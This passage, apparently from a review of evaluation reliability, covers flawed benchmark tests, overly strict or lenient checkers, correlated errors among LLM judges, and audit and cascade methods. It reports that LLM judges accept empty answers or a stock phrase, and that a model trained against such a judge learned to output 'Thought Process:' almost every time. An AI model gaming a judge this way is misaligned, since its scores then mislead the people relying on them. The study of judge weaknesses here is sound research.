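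One problem required a program that could read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description. A correct repair would have failed if it gave the function a different name.

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and flawed tests are likely to be more common among those. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. The share could be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems.

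If no model could pass those 82 problems, they would make up a third of the failures for a model that failed 250 problems, but 82% for one that failed 100. In practice, models passed some of the flawed problems by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

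Epoch AI found similar trouble in FrontierMath. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 135 of the 350 original problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). These 147 problems are the 42% mentioned earlier, and they include 38% of the hardest tier.

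This figure covers the whole benchmark, unlike OpenAI's. It doesn't separate wrong answer keys from faulty questions, although systems-analysis.ru reports that the revision changed both the problem statements and how answers are scored. Either fault could produce a false adversarial example, because a faulty question isn't a fair input and a wrong answer key makes a correct answer look like an error.

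Before the benchmarks' release, three software engineers had independently checked every problem considered for SWE-bench Verified, and mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath. Human reviewers can therefore miss many faults, especially when a problem is long and the fault affects only unusual answers.

### Judges that are too strict or too lenient

A judge creates false examples by being too strict when it decides whether the target's answer is right, and by being too lenient when it decides whether an objection to the answer is sound or an altered input is fair.

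Simple programs that compare an answer with a reference are usually too strict, and may treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones. In an audit of about 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these were written in an unexpected language, format or notation.

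These programs can also accept wrong answers. One mathematics checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Language models used as judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, and an attacker can exploit this. In one study from the review, researchers gave judges a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these empty answers 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When researchers trained a model using a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". These judges are older, but according to the review, larger ones aren't reliably safer. A judge that approves an empty solution might also approve an empty objection to a correct solution.

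In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers became stricter as problems became harder. By the review's figures, one verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Researchers looking for a strong model's mistakes will tend to use hard problems, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary problems could be far too low.

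### When judges share their mistakes

A panel of judges should be more reliable than one judge if its members make mistakes on different cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Across 1,000 cases, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

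Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The correlation is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Here it was 0.391, so the nine judges provided $9/(1+8\times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

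All nine judges gave the same answer in 319 cases, and in 29 of those they were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of the 29 cases may be ambiguous, because Kohli deliberately included many cases on which the 100 people disagreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a stronger correlation among newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs, and each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies gave little protection, since three Gemini models, all from one company, had a lower correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs.

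*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. In that study, language models judged whether a long research report or a record of programming work met one specific requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the programming work.

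Overlap and correlation measure different things. Overlap is usually the number of cases where both judges err, divided by the number where at least one does. If two independent judges are each wrong in 10% of cases, both err in 1% and at least one errs in 19%, so their overlap is about 5%. At that error rate, an overlap of 20% is nearly four times what independent judges would have, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26.

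By the same calculation, the three judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues would have an overlap of about 42%. The judges in the study by Peng and colleagues were therefore probably more independent, but still far from fully so. Some of the difference may be because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements before the test, which might confuse every judge at once.

The judges also erred in different directions. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two judges sometimes overlooked missing steps. Asking the same judge several times helped, but only up to about three to five votes.

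### Adding a second checker

One remedy is to count an error only if two checkers flag it. If each has a false-alarm rate $f$ and their false alarms have a correlation $\rho$, both will flag the same correct answer with probability

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f).$$

The table assumes that each checker has a false-alarm rate of 1% and that the two together flag 80% of the real errors:

| Checkers | Correct answers flagged | Real share of flags, target errs 1% of the time | Real share, target errs 0.01% of the time |
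|---|---|---|---|
| One checker (catches 90%) | 1% | 48% | 0.9% |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 0.56% | 59% | 1.4% |
| Two, correlation 0.07 | 0.08% | 91% | 9% |
| Two, independent | 0.01% | 99% | 44% |

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. This correlation and the one between leading models cover all of the judges' errors on a single task, so false alarms on other tasks may be correlated differently. If the two figures are roughly right for false alarms, adding a second leading model would remove less than half of them, and adding a very different kind of checker would remove more than nine-tenths.

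A more independent panel isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs from one dataset, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They write in their introduction that the mixed panel was the most accurate combination they tested, but their results show this only for the other dataset.

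A second checker that uses a different method, such as running a program on the input that a critic says will make it fail, might be more independent than a second language model. But somebody has to specify the correct output, and the flawed software tests show that this specification can be wrong.

### Audits and control answers

People can also check a random sample of the flagged answers. If 48 out of 100 are real errors, the true share is probably between 38% and 58%. The amateurs' 100 Go examples were such a sample. OpenAI chose often-failed problems, which was a good way to find faulty tests but can't show how common they are in the whole benchmark.

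Estimating how many errors the checker missed requires a second random sample, drawn from the answers it passed, because an audit of flagged answers doesn't include those errors. If only 1 in 10,000 of the passed answers is wrong, even a sample of several thousand will probably contain no errors.

Human auditors also need checking. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people label every case independently, and the groups agreed on 90.4% of them. They settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The 2,458 cases took about 500 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each. At that pace, if only 0.9% of flagged answers are real errors, auditors would work about 23 hours for each real error they confirm.

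Large panels can make an audit look more precise than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 cases, the audit has 1,000 votes but still only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples from one part of a benchmark. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each case once.

A researcher can measure the share of errors a checker catches and its false-alarm rate by giving it answers known to be wrong or right. The wrong answers should be the target's own, found by the same kind of search that the attack uses. According to *Checking the Checkers*, almost all published rates come from fixed sets of answers, so they may miss weaknesses that a search would find.

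Even a repaired checker needs new tests. In one study from the review, researchers retrained judges on inputs that had fooled them. The average number of wrong answers accepted during later training runs fell from 655 to 42. Another search then found new inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

For a superhuman target, the known answers have to come from sources such as chess endgame tables. A checker's results on endgames may not carry over to middlegame positions, for which no table exists.

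### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier check

For the two-stage procedure described earlier, *When to Trust the Cheap Check* derives a rule that decides which answers need the stronger check. Let $w$ be the weak checker's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Take the cost of one strong check as 1, and let $a$ be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and $b$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. The expected cost of accepting is then $a(1-w)$, and that of rejecting is $bw$. Choosing the cheapest option each time gives two thresholds:

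- Reject the answer if $w < 1/b$.
- Accept it if $w > 1 - 1/a$.
- Otherwise, use the strong check.

This holds if the first threshold is lower than the second. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 10 strong checks, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as running 100, the rule accepts answers with scores above 0.9, rejects those below 0.01 and sends the rest to the strong check.

In a search for adversarial examples, $b$ should be very high, because every correct answer that the weak checker rejects becomes a false example. The safest choice is to send every apparent error to the strong check. The weak checker's false alarms then waste time but can't create false examples on their own.

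The rule assumes that the weak checker's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. An adversarial search can break this assumption because it selects answers with low scores, including correct answers that the checker underrates. Among the selected answers scored 0.1, far more than 10% might be correct.

The paper also proposes an algorithm that works without calibrated scores. It adjusts both thresholds as results come back from the strong check. It also sends the strong check a small random share of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected, because its mistakes on those answers would otherwise go undetected. If it spot-checks 5% of them, each spot check counts 20 times in the adjustment to represent the answers it didn't check. Over a long enough run, this keeps both kinds of mistake close to limits the user sets, even if earlier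 results influence which questions come next.

Those limits need to be set carefully when errors are rare. If a user allows the algorithm to reject 1% of correct answers, and the target errs once in 10,000 answers, the algorithm can raise about 100 false alarms for every real error.

The guarantee also assumes the strong check is always correct. That is reasonable for an endgame table, but a human expert or a larger language model may share the weak checker's mistakes. If both checks accept an invalid example, the algorithm will record no error.
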